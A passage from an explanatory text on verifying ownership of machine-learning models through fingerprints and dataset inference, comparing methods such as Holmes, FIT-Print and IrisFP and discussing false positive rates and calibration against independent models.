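The coin-toss assumption is also doubtful, for the same reason as in the threshold example. When the verifier could see only the predicted labels, independent models got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong with one version and 39.9% with the other, rather than the 50% expected from coin tosses. If every bit had those error rates and the bits were unrelated, the false positive rates would be about 3.5% and 0.3%, rather than one in a billion. Shao and colleagues observed no false positives in this setting, but the margin was much smaller than the formula implies.

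In the version that compares pairs of images, an independent model that barely reacts to the alterations will produce mostly $+1$ bits, so it would accidentally match a registered pattern made up largely of $+1$ bits. A verifier would need to require a balanced pattern. FIT-Print also relies on a trusted registry that records timestamps, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the method resists false claims.

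### Removing what similar models have in common

Holmes tries to separate what a model learned from the owner's particular images from what any similar model would learn. It assumes that the images the owner's model fits best, those with the lowest loss, carry the most information specific to that dataset. The owner trains two extra models:

- a "poisoned" model, made by training the owner's model further after marking its best-learned 10% of images and giving them a wrong label, which is meant to erase the specific information and keep the common features;
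- a "benign" model, made by fine-tuning the same pretrained network on the owner's data without the best-learned 50% of images.

Write $V(x)$, $P(x)$ and $B(x)$ for the outputs of the owner's, poisoned and benign models. A small classifier learns to distinguish

$$V(x) - P(x) \qquad\text{from}\qquad B(x) - P(x).$$

Subtracting the poisoned model's output is meant to cancel the common features. For a suspect model $S$, the owner feeds $S(x) - P(x)$ to the classifier for each of 100 images and tests whether the classifier gives the owner's answer significantly more often than the other.

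Zhu and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01. Holmes identified six kinds of copy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with p-values of about $10^{-4}$ or lower. The p-values for the independent models were 0.20 and 0.99, while dataset inference wrongly identified both as copies. Holmes needed both of its extra models to avoid this mistake on CIFAR-10. Without the poisoned model, the independent model's p-value fell to $10^{-15}$, and without the benign one it fell to $10^{-10}$.

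However, the two independent models were relatively easy cases. Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned one on a broad collection of small images instead of CIFAR-10, and the other on different ImageNet classes from the owner's. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on the other half of the owner's dataset, as they did when testing dataset inference. The result also depends on the settings. Poisoning 20% of the images instead of 10% lowered the independent model's p-value from 0.20 to 0.04. Holmes needs the suspect model's class probabilities as well as its labels. Like dataset inference, it also assumes that the data are private, because an honest developer's model trained on the same images could learn the same specific information.

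### Measuring the match rate of independent models

A judge can avoid guessing the match rate by measuring it on independent models trained on the same data. Suppose the judge trains $n$ such models and accuses a suspect only if it matches more often than all of them. If the suspect is innocent and its developer trained it in the same way, each of the $n + 1$ models is equally likely to have the highest match rate. The false positive rate is then at most

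$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This guarantee holds even when matches are correlated across inputs, because the test compares whole models rather than single answers. But it needs many models. Limiting the false-positive rate to 5% takes 19, and limiting it to 0.2% takes 499.

Researchers usually calibrate with fewer models and accept a weaker guarantee. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) used 13 unrelated language models to set its threshold. In two tests on other models, its method recognized 89% and 98% of the derived models and wrongly flagged 0% and 1.2% of the unrelated ones. An earlier method, TRAP, wrongly flagged 57% and 63%. The 13 models came from families such as GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen, so these results don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a competitor's model trained on nearly the same text as the owner's.

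In IrisFP, Geng and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each fingerprint, based on its match rates on a set of copies and a set of independent models. A fingerprint that many independent models match can therefore have a different threshold from one that few match.

*EverTracer* (2025) describes a similar problem with tests for memorized text in language models. A model gives common phrases a high probability even if it never saw the owner's documents, which can look like memorization. To correct for this, *EverTracer* compares the suspect model with a reference model trained on the same data distribution. It detected more copies with this correction at a fixed false positive rate of 5%.

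Calibration protects an honest developer only if the judge's models have as much in common with the owner's model as the developer's model does. If the developer used the owner's public dataset, the judge should train on it too. If the data are private, the judge could still calibrate an adversarial fingerprint using models trained on the owner's examples. This would be a demanding test of the owner's claim, because few honest competitors' models would have that much in common with the owner's. Dataset inference counts any model trained on the owner's examples as stolen, so the judge would need to train on a separate sample from the same distribution.

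No threshold can separate copies from independent models if their results overlap. Liu and colleagues measured the gap in dataset inference as a percentage, where a higher value is stronger evidence of theft. On CIFAR-10, the highest value among independent models was 90.0% and the lowest among copies was 72.8%, so a threshold low enough to flag every copy would also have flagged at least one independent model.
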